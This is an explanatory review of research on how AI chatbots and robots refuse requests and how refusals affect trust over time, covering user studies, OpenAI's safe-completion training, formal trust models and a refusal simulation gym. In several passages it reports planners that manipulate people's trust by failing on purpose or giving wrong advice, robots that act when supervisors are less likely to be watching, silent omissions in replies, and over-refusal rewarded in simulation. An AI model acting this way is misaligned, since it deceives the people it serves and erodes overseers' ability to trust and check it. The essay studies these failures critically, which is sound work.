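Zheng and colleagues report that people with malicious motives reacted more negatively to refusals than people with benign motives did. But adding up their coefficients for each combination of motive and response gives the opposite result for satisfaction with all three open forms of refusal. A flat refusal scored 2.4 when the motive was malicious and 1.7 when it was benign, so participants did give some credit to a warranted refusal. Partial compliance scored 4.1 for both motives.

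The motive still mattered much less than the response. The best predictor of every rating was how well participants thought the reply matched their expectations about what the chatbot should share. On an effect-size scale from 0 to 1, this match scored 0.733 for satisfaction, while motive scored 0.000. But this is weak evidence that meeting expectations causes satisfaction, because participants rated both together just after reading the reply, and people who are pleased with an answer tend to say it was what they expected. The negligible effect of motive is also hard to interpret, because participants were playing a part and the researchers couldn't check how seriously they took it.

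The choice of questions favoured compliance. One was about how vaccines work, and in the malicious version the user was drafting a speech against vaccination. Another was about the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing either outright looks absurd, and a general answer to either leaves out little that anyone needs. Partial compliance might do worse with someone who needs a specific figure, like the carer who asked about paracetamol.

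The researchers then gave the same kinds of response to six automatic scorers. Five were reward models, which grade a language model's replies during training so that it learns to produce ones that score well. The sixth was GPT-4o acting as a judge. Partial compliance often ranked last among the ways of withholding, and several scorers ranked flat refusal first when the motive was malicious. The nine language models in the study also used partial compliance less than other forms of refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reward models undervalue what users prefer. They may be right, but the partial replies were deliberately vague, and marking down vague answers isn't obviously a mistake.

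### What a refusal implies about the person

Ethical refusals may do worse than technical ones because calling a request harmful or wrong blames the person who asked. A refusal that cites inability puts the blame on the chatbot, and one that cites company policy puts it on the company. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of refusals around this difference and applies it to 3,200 replies that 16 models gave to harmful requests. The taxonomy covers whether the model complied, what reason it gave for not complying, and how it worded the reply.

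Seventy percent of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited policy and 1% cited inability. The mix varied between models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those released in early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer. A refusal that apologises can still judge the user. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, found that chatbots tended to begin refusals apologetically and then regulate the user's morals.

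About 40% of refusals on suicide and self-harm described the request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude towards people who may already feel ashamed. Expressions of concern could also imply a judgement, as when one model refused a request for violent instructions and then suggested that the user see a mental health professional about thoughts of harming others. Li and colleagues studied only the models' replies, so they measured how often refusals blame the user but not how much users mind. The votes in Pasch's study are consistent with users minding, but the ethical and technical refusals in that study also answered different requests.

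Experiments with robots come closer to testing the effect of blame. Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019), in *Tact in Noncompliance*, showed 58 people videos of a robot teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked the robot either for a hint about how to win or to check an absent student's wallet for money. The robot replied with a question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong. Ratings of whether the robot was too harsh, too polite or too direct depended on both the request and the reply. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. Ratings of how much people liked the robot support this less clearly, because a statistical model in which the best wording varied with the request fitted slightly worse than one in which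 it didn't.

Robots have more reasons to refuse than chatbots usually give. *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’* (Briggs, Williams and colleagues, 2021) lists five conditions for a robot to accept a command: it knows how to do the task, is physically able to do it, has time given its other goals, is obligated to the person giving the command, and would break no norm by obeying. A robot that says which condition failed helps the person decide what to do next. They can wait if the robot is busy, or ask someone with the authority if it doesn't take orders from them.

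Briggs and colleagues also describe an experiment that recorded what people did after a refusal. Participants told a small humanoid robot to knock down towers of cans, including a red one it had just built. The robot protested when told to knock down the red tower, and gave in only after repeated requests. Nearly everyone who still had other towers standing responded by sending the robot to one of those, and between a third and a half of participants ended the task before the robot gave in. A refusal can therefore change behaviour in ways that a satisfaction score doesn't capture. The experiment was a single session, however, and someone who came back for a second would already know that persistence worked.

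### OpenAI's safe-completion training

OpenAI has changed its training in a way that fits much of this evidence. Its earlier models learned to judge from the request whether to comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to phrasing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and flatly refused the blunter one.

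Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, judges the reply instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal with a short reason and alternatives. It then practises on safety-related requests and receives a reward for each reply:

r = h × s

Here h is the reply's helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A reply can help directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, through good alternatives or a clear and well-reasoned refusal. Suppose a complete set of dangerous instructions scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A refusal with reasons and useful alternatives might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. The model therefore has an incentive to help as far as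 the safety rules allow. If a user clearly states an intention to do harm, OpenAI's policy still calls for a refusal, even of general information.

OpenAI trained two similar models that differed only in their safety training, to isolate the effect of safe-completion training. Reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's safety policy compared the models' replies to requests about illicit behaviour. They rated the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. OpenAI's automatic scores also show large gains in helpfulness, but they are less informative because flat refusals always get the lowest mark under the scoring guide.

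Safe completion resembles partial compliance, but it can be open about what it leaves out. In Yuan and colleagues' example, GPT-5 first says that it can't help with detailed instructions for igniting pyrotechnics and names the kinds of detail it is omitting. It then suggests standards and manufacturers' data to consult and offers to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers. A user who reads this knows to look elsewhere for the omitted details.

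The training doesn't guarantee that openness. The reward formula credits clear refusals as indirect help but has no separate term for disclosure, so a reply that silently left out the dangerous part could also earn a high reward if the grader found it useful. OpenAI's reviewers didn't compare open omissions with silent ones. *ALTSTEER* (2026) is stricter, steering a model towards explanations and alternatives while keeping the refusal explicit.

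### From one rating to repeated use

Zheng and colleagues showed each participant every form of refusal only once so that people wouldn't learn the pattern and anticipate it. This was a sensible way to measure first impressions, but regular users do learn the pattern, so the study left out the process that matters most in the long run.

Ratings of partial compliance could fall the most as people learn how it works, because part of its appeal may depend on people not realising that the system held something back. Participants rated it as more transparent than flat refusal, even though, by definition, it doesn't tell the user about the omission. They could judge only how transparent the reply seemed. When the motive was malicious, and withholding was therefore warranted, they already rated the explained refusal as slightly more transparent than partial compliance (4.6 against 4.3).

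Suppose the carer's chatbot had answered her paracetamol question with two pleasant paragraphs on reading labels. She might have rated the reply well that evening, but when she later needed the dose, or saw a rival chatbot give it, she would have realised that the reply had avoided her question. After a few such discoveries, she could reasonably wonder what else the chatbot was leaving out, even on subjects where its answers were complete. An open refusal doesn't create that doubt, because she knows which questions went unanswered. Briggs and colleagues similarly argue that people may lose trust in robots that appear to accept a command but never carry it out, once they detect the pretence.

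The preference for partial replies over refusals might also last with repeated use. Participants noticed that partial replies were incomplete, rating them 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, but still preferred them to refusals. General information is also useful each time, whatever the user thinks of the motive behind it. The published ratings can't separate the value of that information from the value of not hearing "no", because no condition gave the same general information while openly stating that something was missing. The ratings also can't show whether regular users come to resent soft refusals, which interviews and panel studies could investigate.

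People's expectations could affect how they rate a refusal, however it is worded. If people judge a reply against what they expected, someone who has learned that a chatbot never discusses doses may rate its tenth refusal higher than its first, even though the service is no better. Zheng and colleagues found that the response people had just seen strongly predicted what they called ethically appropriate, and they suggest that a model's behaviour shapes people's views of how it should behave. If so, people could come to accept a bad policy only because they are used to it.

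Ratings couldn't show which requests a system should refuse, even if they stayed stable for months. Participants playing malicious users rated full compliance 5.4 for satisfaction and 5.8 for ethical appropriateness, higher than any form of withholding. Those ratings are partly justified because the questions were mild, and explaining how vaccines work does little harm whoever asks. But Arena voters also preferred compliance on requests that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, where ethical refusals won 11% of contests and lost 43%. A developer who trained a model only to win such votes would be teaching it to comply with harmful requests. Ratings are more useful for choosing how to word a refusal, after developers have used evidence about harm to decide which requests to refuse.

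## Formal models of trust over repeated encounters

Formal models offer a faster way to study how trust changes than following people for months. A modeller writes a rule for how each encounter changes a person's trust, then uses it to calculate how trust would change over a series of encounters. Nearly all existing rules come from research on robots and automated equipment that succeed or fail at tasks and seldom refuse them. To apply these rules to refusals, a modeller must also decide whether to count a refusal as a success, a failure or neither, and the predictions depend heavily on that choice.

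### The Beta model

One of the simplest rules keeps two running totals, a for good experiences and b for bad ones, and predicts trust from their proportions:

trust = a ÷ (a + b)

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed this version for people who work with robots. The Beta model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values from 0 to 1. The totals a and b define the distribution, and the formula gives its average. Both totals start above zero to reflect what the person expected beforehand. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. For most people in the study, a failure added more than a success. As the totals grow, each new experience changes trust less, so trust stabilizes.

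Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who supervised four simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. They gave the model each person's first ten reports and every tenth report after that, and it predicted the rest with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. But some people's trust fluctuated in ways the model couldn't capture, and four people reported almost no trust however well the drones performed. The session lasted only about an hour, so the test provides little evidence about trust over weeks or months.

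Suppose a new chatbot user starts with a = b = 1, so trust starts at 0.5, and every experience has a weight of 1. Over a month the user gets 18 helpful answers, which raise a to 19, and 4 refusals. The effect of the refusals depends on how the user counts them. The last column of the table shows where trust would settle if the same mix continued indefinitely. That value is rs ÷ (rs + (1 − r)f), where r is the share of counted encounters that go well, s is the weight of a success and f is the weight of a failure.

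| How the user counts a refusal | a | b | Trust after the month | Trust in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a success | 23 | 1 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Not at all | 19 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| As one failure | 19 | 5 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| As three failures | 19 | 13 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The same chatbot with the same refusals could therefore end the month with a trust of 0.59 or 0.96. The equations don't cover refusals, because the drones never refused anything, so choosing between these values requires data on how people react to refusals. People may also count some refusals differently from others. If a user thinks two of the four were right and two were wrong, trust comes to 0.88. More experience doesn't necessarily correct undertrust. In the bottom row, a user who counts each refusal as three failures settles at 0.60, although 82% of the encounters were helpful.

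The order of events affects trust along the way but not the final figure. If refusals count as failures, one at the first encounter lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.33, while one after 18 helpful answers lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.90. Ignoring order in the final figure is probably the model's least realistic feature for chatbots, because a user who meets the refusals first may leave before getting the 18 helpful answers, just as the carer in the earlier example stopped asking about medicines.

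The basic model also never discounts old experiences, whereas the "leaky" trust equation in *When Robots Say No* (2025) gives them less weight over time. The basic model leaves out what people hear from each other as well, which *TIP* (2023) adds for teams of people and robots. In that model, if a colleague trusts a robot less than I do, my own trust falls, and it falls further the more I trust the colleague. A chatbot's reputation for refusing could spread in the same way to people it has never refused.

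### False alarms and the cry-wolf effect

A warning system's false alarms resemble unwarranted refusals, and its missed dangers resemble unsafe compliance. Designers of safety-critical equipment generally prefer false alarms to misses. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) explains that they therefore set the alarm threshold very low, and most alarms turn out to be false. Operators often come to trust such alarms less, respond more slowly and sometimes stop responding, which is called the cry-wolf effect.

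Researchers distinguish between compliance with a warning system, which means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance on it, which means taking no action while it is silent. In theory the two should be independent, because compliance should depend on how many alarms are real and reliance on how many silences are safe. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Experiments on the question have found that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

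With a chatbot, the first response corresponds to taking a refusal as a sign that the request is dangerous, and the second to assuming that a request is safe because the chatbot answered it. If the experimental pattern carries over, unwarranted refusals would weaken both responses. After the chatbot refused her harmless question about paracetamol, the carer might dismiss its refusal about sleeping tablets as also unwarranted, and she might trust its answers less.

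The cry-wolf effect doesn't always appear. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored both the more reliable and the less reliable warnings. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers heeded warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study, false alarms helped because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a real hazard.

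Feedback may explain part of the variation. Wiczorek and Meyer had 80 students sort faulty products from sound ones with an aid that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. Students with the better aid used it too little. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right raised their trust, their use of the aid and their performance. Students with the worse aid used it too much even with feedback. An operator who checks a false alarm learns that nothing was wrong, but a chatbot user whose request is refused usually never learns whether an answer would have been safe.

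A more basic problem with the comparison to alarms is that a refusal blocks the user, whereas an alarm only warns. An operator can check a false alarm and carry on, but a refused user has to reword the request, look elsewhere or go without. Users who stop trusting refusals can't ignore them as operators ignore alarms, so they may keep rewording their requests or stop asking.

A missed alarm often hurts the operator, who then has a reason to trust the system less. Unsafe compliance is the equivalent miss for an AI, but it gives the user what they asked for, and the harm may fall on somebody else or come much later, so the user may well count it as a success. In the Beta example, turning all four refusals into answers gives a trust of 0.96, whether or not the refusals were warranted.

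### Planning that takes trust into account

A robot can also use a trust model to choose its actions. It can't observe a person's trust directly, so it estimates it, updates the estimate from what the person does, and picks the actions that should give the best total result over the remaining encounters. Engineers call this a partially observable Markov decision process.

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) applied a model of trust to a robot arm clearing a table of three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The person could take over any object. A robot that ignored trust reached for the glass first, because it was worth the most, and nervous participants often intervened. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles, where a failure would have carried no penalty, and left the glass until last. Participants took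 over the glass less often with the trust-aware robot, by 31% in an online experiment with 201 people and by 71% in a laboratory experiment with 20.

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, studied a robot whose most efficient route can look like a mistake to its supervisor, who has a different map. While trust is in the lower half of the scale, the robot takes the route the supervisor expects, even though it is less efficient. Once trust is in the upper half, the robot takes the most efficient route.

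The experiment had 79 participants and ten rounds. In each round, participants either watched the robot, with the power to stop it, or earned extra points by labelling images. One group worked with the trust-aware robot. The other three had a robot that always took the expected route, always took the most efficient route, or chose between the two at random. Average trust in the last round was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the most efficient route. The robot that always took the expected route gained trust faster but required more travel and supervision overall. These averages exclude everyone who watched three rounds or fewer, some of whom may have been the most trusting participants.

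A refusal policy could follow this pattern by giving full reasons to new users and shorter refusals to people who already understand the rule. However, the experiment didn't include any refusals. The closest equivalent in this literature is a robot that asks for help, because it hands the task back to the person, much as a knowledge-based refusal does.

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) used a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. A supervisor could take over at any time, and the robot sometimes asked for help. They fitted a model, in which trust is either high or low, to the behaviour of 33 people. When the robot asked for help with a hard task, high trust stayed high, and low trust became high with a probability of 0.13. The uncertainty on that estimate is 0.17, so the improvement may not be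 real. Asking for help with an easy task did not change trust. In the terms of the Beta example, people counted a request for help as neutral or slightly good.

The model's other estimates suggest that the Beta model's fixed weights are too simple. Failure at an easy task turned high trust into low with a probability of 0.71, compared with 0.33 for a hard task. Low trust often became high again after success at a hard task, but not after success at an easy one. If refusals work similarly, declining an easy question would reduce trust more than declining a difficult one, and answering a series of easy questions might not restore it.

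The researchers used these estimates to compute a policy under which the robot asks for help with hard tasks unless the probability that trust is high exceeds 0.73. They recruited 20 new participants and analysed data from 18, each of whom worked with both this robot and one that never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other, and participants also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot. Because the other robot never asked, the study doesn't show how much of the benefit came from timing requests by trust and how much came from asking for help with hard tasks at all. Participants could also do the task themselves when asked, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about drug interactions usually can't work out the answer alone.

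Trust can also conflict with completing a task. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) studied a self-driving car that must repeatedly merge into a human driver's lane. If the car always gives way, drivers learn this and stop letting it in. The BAIT controller estimates how far the driver expects the car to yield, then balances acting predictably, which builds trust, against acting unpredictably, which keeps the driver cautious.

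Thirty people drove a simulator through 20 merges with each of three versions. The version that favoured trust received a median trust rating of 5 out of 7, but participants exploited it more as the merges went on. The version that favoured influence received a 2. A third, which switched between the two according to recent results, received a 3, and drivers gave way to it about as much as to the influence version.

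Users can exploit a chatbot that gives in when they repeat a refused request, much as drivers can exploit a cautious car. Making the chatbot unpredictable would be a poor remedy. The car has to brake to avoid a crash, but a chatbot can decline the same request in the same way every time, so users gain nothing by pushing. In Mun and colleagues' simulations, a predictably assertive car did no better than a predictably yielding one, but this result largely follows from a rule that made the simulated drivers aggressive whenever the car stayed predictable for long. The human drivers never met a car that was both firm and predictable, which is the version most like a good refusal policy.

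### The hazard of maximizing trust

If a system's reward depends on trust as a model measures it, the system may learn to look trustworthy without deserving trust. In the Beta model, for example, if users count refusals as failures, a chatbot gets the most trust by never refusing. If users ignore refusals but notice mistakes, it gets the most trust by declining every question it might get wrong, even when a tentative answer would be useful. Neither policy depends on which requests are dangerous.

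Chen and colleagues found similar behavior in simulation. They gave the robot a 90% chance of failing with the wine glass and compared a planner that maximized trust with one that maximized the value of the work. The trust-maximizing planner had the robot reach for the glass first, when the person trusted it least and was most likely to take over, so that the person would seldom see it fail. Its average score was −1.65, compared with −1.36 for the other planner.

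The better-scoring planner wasn't honest either. When the person seemed too trusting, it failed with the bottles on purpose so that they would step in before the robot tried the glass. This brought the person's trust closer to what the robot deserved, but by misleading them. The robot arm couldn't speak, but a chatbot can say that it is unreliable on a subject without staging a failure.

How much a planner manipulates people also depends on how it models their response to advice. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates a robot that searches buildings for threats and advises a human partner whether to wear protective gear. When the model assumed that a distrustful partner does the opposite of what the robot recommends, the planner learned to give wrong advice at low trust and sometimes to lower trust further. When the model assumed that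 a distrustful partner ignores the advice and uses their own judgement, the manipulation disappeared. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) describes the general mechanism, in which people treat a robot's actions as straightforward evidence of its objective, and a robot that plans for this can exploit it to pursue that objective more efficiently.

One reply is to set a target band for trust, as *When Robots Say No* does, instead of maximizing it. A band removes the incentive to keep pushing trust up. But somebody has to choose its limits, and a band from 0.6 to 0.8 suits a system that deserves 0.7 but is too high for one that deserves 0.4. A system could also stay inside the band by deception, as the robot with the bottles did.

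Tying trust to accuracy deals with the first of these problems. Guo and colleagues gave their robot a bonus for correct recommendations, largest early in the mission. This removed most of the manipulation. When trust started at 0.67, the bonus barely worsened the mission score. When trust started at 0.33 and the robot was accurate, the bonus raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 but worsened the mission score from −768 to −833. A more general version would penalize any gap between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness, using the subtraction from *CRiDiT*. The measure of trustworthiness would have to come from a source the system can't influence.

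Accuracy matters most when trust leads people to stop checking. Zahedi and colleagues' planner reserves surprising routes for supervisors who trust the robot, partly because those supervisors are less likely to be watching. This is harmless if the robot's map is right, which the researchers assume. They suggest that a robot that is uncertain about its map should plan for a small chance of failing while unwatched, and attach a heavy penalty to that failure, so that it doesn't build more trust than it deserves.

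### When disobedience serves the person

A planner could also leave trust out of its goal and aim at what the person gains. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, use this standard to work out when a robot should disobey. In their model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives an order that doesn't serve it. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far and then decides what to do. The benefit of letting it decide is:

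advantage = expected value of the robot's action − expected value of the action ordered

A robot's advantage is how much more its actions benefit the person than obedience would, so a robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences, never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better if the person's orders are imperfect. The more mistakes the person makes, the larger the advantage eventually becomes, although the robot learns more slowly from unreliable orders. Eventually it obeys only the orders that are right. The carer's question about the sleeping tablets fits this case if she wanted both of them to get some rest safely.

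The proof requires the robot's model to be correct. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys too often, and the person can end up worse off than with a blindly obedient robot. Including irrelevant considerations is much safer, because the robot becomes more obedient and still reaches the full advantage in time. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience.

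One safeguard tested in simulation has the robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have taken the same action based on preferences inferred from that order alone. If it often would not have, its model of the person's preferences is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when its model was incomplete, and just as well when its model was complete.

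For chatbots, this is a good argument against over-refusal. A system that has no information about a nurse's job lacks the context that explains a question about overdoses, so it should be slow to conclude that the nurse is better off without an answer. The argument is much weaker for requests that could hurt other people, because the model includes only one person's interests and leaves out those of others, such as the carer's father.

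The person in this model also keeps giving orders whether or not the robot obeyed the last one, so disobeying never reduces their trust. The Beta model includes the person's reaction to a refusal but not whether the refusal helped them. Judging a refusal policy over many encounters requires a single model in which the person sometimes asks for the wrong thing and their later requests depend on how the system responded.

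## Simulating a robot that refuses and a person who reacts

The closest thing to such a model is the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, which Dmytro Kuzmenko and Nadiya Shvai describe in *When Robots Say No*. A "gym" is software in which a learning system practises. Here, a simulated person gives a robot a series of commands, some of them dangerous, and the person's trust and mood change with each response. Researchers can therefore score a refusal policy on harm, refusals and trust in the same run. The simulated person is only a few equations, so any finding about trust depends on what those equations include. Other researchers have a language model play the user. This makes the conversations more lifelike, but the model may not react as people do.

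### How the Gym works

At each step the robot receives a command and an estimate of its risk, from 0 to 1. The estimate is the true risk plus random noise, so a harmless command can look dangerous. The robot chooses one of seven actions. It can comply, refuse flatly, or refuse with an explanation that is neutral, empathic (voicing concern about harm) or constructive (offering a safer option). It can also ask for clarification or propose an alternative without refusing first.

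Asking for clarification halves the standard deviation of the noise in the robot's risk estimate. Suppose a command has a true risk of 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. The estimate will exceed 0.5 about 31% of the time, but only about 16% of the time after one question. A robot that refuses everything above 0.5 would therefore wrongly refuse this command about half as often if it asked first.

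If the robot carries out a risky command, harm follows with a probability that depends on the person. After each step, trust changes by this rule:

new trust = (1 − λ) × old trust + s − v + e

Here λ is the leak, the share of trust that fades at each step. The gain s applies if the outcome was safe, the loss v if the robot caused harm, and the gain e if the robot explained a refusal. Each is zero otherwise. Mood follows a similar rule. It improves after an empathic or constructive refusal and worsens after a flat one.

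The Gym has seven kinds of person, or personas, four used in training and three used only in testing. They differ in risk tolerance, impatience, receptivity and consistency. The software models these traits more simply than their names imply. Impatience, for example, sets the amount of noise in the robot's risk estimate, so the robot judges risk less accurately with an impatient person, but that person doesn't give up any sooner.

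The robot learns by trial and error, guided by a reward. The reward rises when the robot makes progress on the task and falls when it causes harm, which has the largest weight. Each refusal or request for clarification lowers the reward slightly, while explanations, alternatives and refusals of truly risky commands earn small bonuses. The robot also receives a penalty when trust goes outside the range 0.6 to 0.8.

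### The survey behind the trust equation

Kuzmenko and Shvai based the Gym's social effects on a survey of 54 people, mostly aged 18 to 24 and living in Ukraine. Each participant read ten short scenarios in which somebody gave a robot a dangerous order. In one, a supervisor asked the robot to carry a crate heavier than its rated capacity. Participants then read one of three randomly assigned responses. The robot lifted the crate, refused because it was worried that somebody could get hurt, or refused and offered to fetch a dolly.

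Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused empathically and 6.20 when it refused constructively. So people can trust a robot much more for refusing, at least when they can see that the order is dangerous. The two styles of refusal earned nearly the same trust, although participants judged constructive refusals the safest and empathic ones the most empathic.

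All ten orders were dangerous, so nobody rated an unwarranted refusal. Nobody rated a flat refusal or a neutral explanation, so the survey can't show how much an explanation adds. Kuzmenko and Shvai acknowledge that they had no ratings for the clarifying questions and stand-alone alternatives they modelled. The survey only supports a comparison between obeying a dangerous order and refusing it considerately, and the Gym's other social effects are largely assumptions.

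The trust band comes from the same ratings. Kuzmenko and Shvai converted them to a scale from 0 to 1, took the average of about 0.70 as the ideal level of trust, and allowed 0.10 on either side. That average includes the ratings of the robot that complied, which scored 0.31 on the new scale, while the two refusals scored 0.85 and 0.87. The "ideal" therefore depends on how often the survey showed each response. Leaving out the compliant robot would have raised it to about 0.86, but neither figure measures how much trust the robot deserves.

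### How the policies performed

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four simple rules with a learned policy over 100 episodes, each a series of commands from one person. One rule always complies. Another refuses whenever the estimated risk exceeds a fixed threshold. A third uses a threshold that changes with trust and mood, and chooses between empathic and constructive refusals. The fourth uses a statistical model of the survey ratings to decide when and how to refuse. They trained the learned policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method.

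| Policy | Harm (%) | Refusals per episode | Justified refusals (%) | F1 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 70.2 | 0 | – | 0 | 0.16 |
| Fixed risk threshold | 25.8 | 10.6 | 91 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| Moving threshold | 25.9 | 10.7 | 86 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Survey model | 24.9 | 10.8 | 87 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Learned (PPO) | 0.5 | 19.2 | 78 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Kuzmenko and Shvai call the first score unsafe compliance, but it counts a risky command only if the robot carried it out and harm followed. If harm follows half the time, a score of 2% means the robot carried out 4% of risky commands. F1 combines the precision and recall of the refusals, as in the safety tests.

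The three rules that refuse did about equally well on harm and refused about equally often, but trust ranged from 0.26 to 0.52. The difference probably comes from how the refusals are worded, since the two rules with higher trust choose a considerate style. This is weak evidence that real people trust a robot more when it explains itself, because the trust equation is designed to increase trust when the robot gives an explanation.

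The learned policy caused almost no harm but made about four unwarranted refusals per episode, compared with one for the fixed threshold. Trust in it still ended at 0.98. Its safety record probably explains most of that trust, but the unwarranted refusals evidently reduced it very little.

Kuzmenko and Shvai then trained several versions of the learned policy and tested them under familiar and stressful conditions. The stress tests use the three unfamiliar personas and add disturbances such as noisier risk estimates, more frequent harm and a more distrustful user. One version has a memory of earlier steps. Another, masked PPO, blocks the robot from complying when risk is high. Lagrangian PPO sets a limit on violations and penalizes the robot for exceeding it. The last four rows of the table are ablations, which each remove one part of the standard version. Each cell gives the familiar result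 first and the stress-test result second.

| Version | Harm (%) | Refusals per episode | F1 | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 1.7 / 9.9 | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9 / 11.4 | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Masked | 1.3 / 8.3 | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.79 / 0.71 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Lagrangian | 1.5 / 8.9 | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.77 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.46 |
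| No mood signals | 3.1 / 12.0 | 9.5 / 18 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.29 |
| No clarifying or alternatives | 5.0 / 12.5 | 13.0 / 19.3 | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.90 / 0.36 |
| No gradual training | 1.5 / 8.8 | 16.7 / 30.1 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.98 / 0.46 |
| No trust penalty | 1.2 / 8.4 | 16.6 / 30.8 | 0.81 / 0.70 | 0.99 / 0.54 |

Under stress, every version caused several times as much harm, refused more often and lost much of the person's trust. The project page for *When Robots Say No* calls masking the best overall compromise, and the stress results support that. But masking doesn't eliminate unsafe compliance, though the abstract claims it does. Harm still followed 8.3% of risky commands under stress, presumably because the mask relies on the same noisy risk estimates.

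Removing clarifying questions and alternatives lowered F1 the most, from 0.81 to 0.46 under familiar conditions. This is plausible, since a robot that can't ask questions can't reduce its uncertainty. Kuzmenko and Shvai also call these options essential for user acceptance. The simulation can't establish that, because nobody rated a robot that asks questions, and the simulated person in the Gym minds five questions in a row no more than one.

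Removing the trust penalty made little difference. With familiar personas, every learned version ended with trust of 0.88 or more, above the band the penalty was supposed to enforce. Kuzmenko and Shvai also mark higher trust as better in their tables, although by their own standard trust above the band, such as 0.99, is overtrust.

### Why over-refusal costs no trust

The trust equation has no term for an unwarranted refusal, but it does have a gain for an explained one. To see the consequence, suppose that the same mix of events continues indefinitely. Trust then settles where the gains and losses at each step balance the leak:

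long-run trust = (s × share of safe steps − v × share of harmful steps + e × share of explained refusals) ÷ λ

Suppose the leak is 0.1, a safe step and an explanation each add 0.05 to trust, and harm subtracts 0.3. Suppose also that 90% of steps are safe and 2% are harmful. If the robot refuses 40% of commands and explains each refusal, trust settles at (0.045 − 0.006 + 0.020) ÷ 0.1 = 0.59. If it refuses 80%, trust settles at 0.79. The extra refusals prevent no harm, since 2% of steps are harmful in both cases, but they raise trust from just below the band to just inside its upper limit. The robot therefore avoids the penalty by refusing twice as often.

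This calculation treats a refused command as a safe step. A stricter count includes only commands that the robot carries out without harm. Safe steps then fall from 58% to 18% as refusals rise from 40% to 80%, but trust settles at 0.43 at both refusal rates. So even by this count, refusing a harmless command with an explanation builds as much trust as carrying it out.

A penalty for unwarranted refusals could reverse the result. Suppose the first 40% of refusals are warranted and the additional 40% are not. On the generous reading, a loss of 0.05 for each unwarranted refusal brings trust back to 0.59, and a loss of 0.1 lowers it to 0.39. Whether the cautious robot or the permissive one earns more trust therefore depends on the size of this penalty, which the survey couldn't measure. A new survey that included robots that refuse harmless orders could measure it.

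The published results match the pattern the equation would produce. Across the eight learned versions, under familiar conditions, those that refused more had higher trust, with a correlation of 0.93. This correlation has more than one possible cause, because the two versions with the lowest trust also did the most harm. But if refusals annoyed the simulated person, one would expect versions that refused more to have lower trust.

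Kuzmenko and Shvai describe Lagrangian PPO as safe but overcautious, with reduced trust as a drawback. The trust equation doesn't support that explanation, because a refusal at most forgoes the trust gained from a safe step. Masked PPO refused slightly more often under stress than Lagrangian PPO and kept more trust (0.58 against 0.46). The reward penalizes each refusal, which may discourage the robot from refusing during training, but the penalty doesn't affect the person's trust.

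### The refusal threshold and the length of an episode

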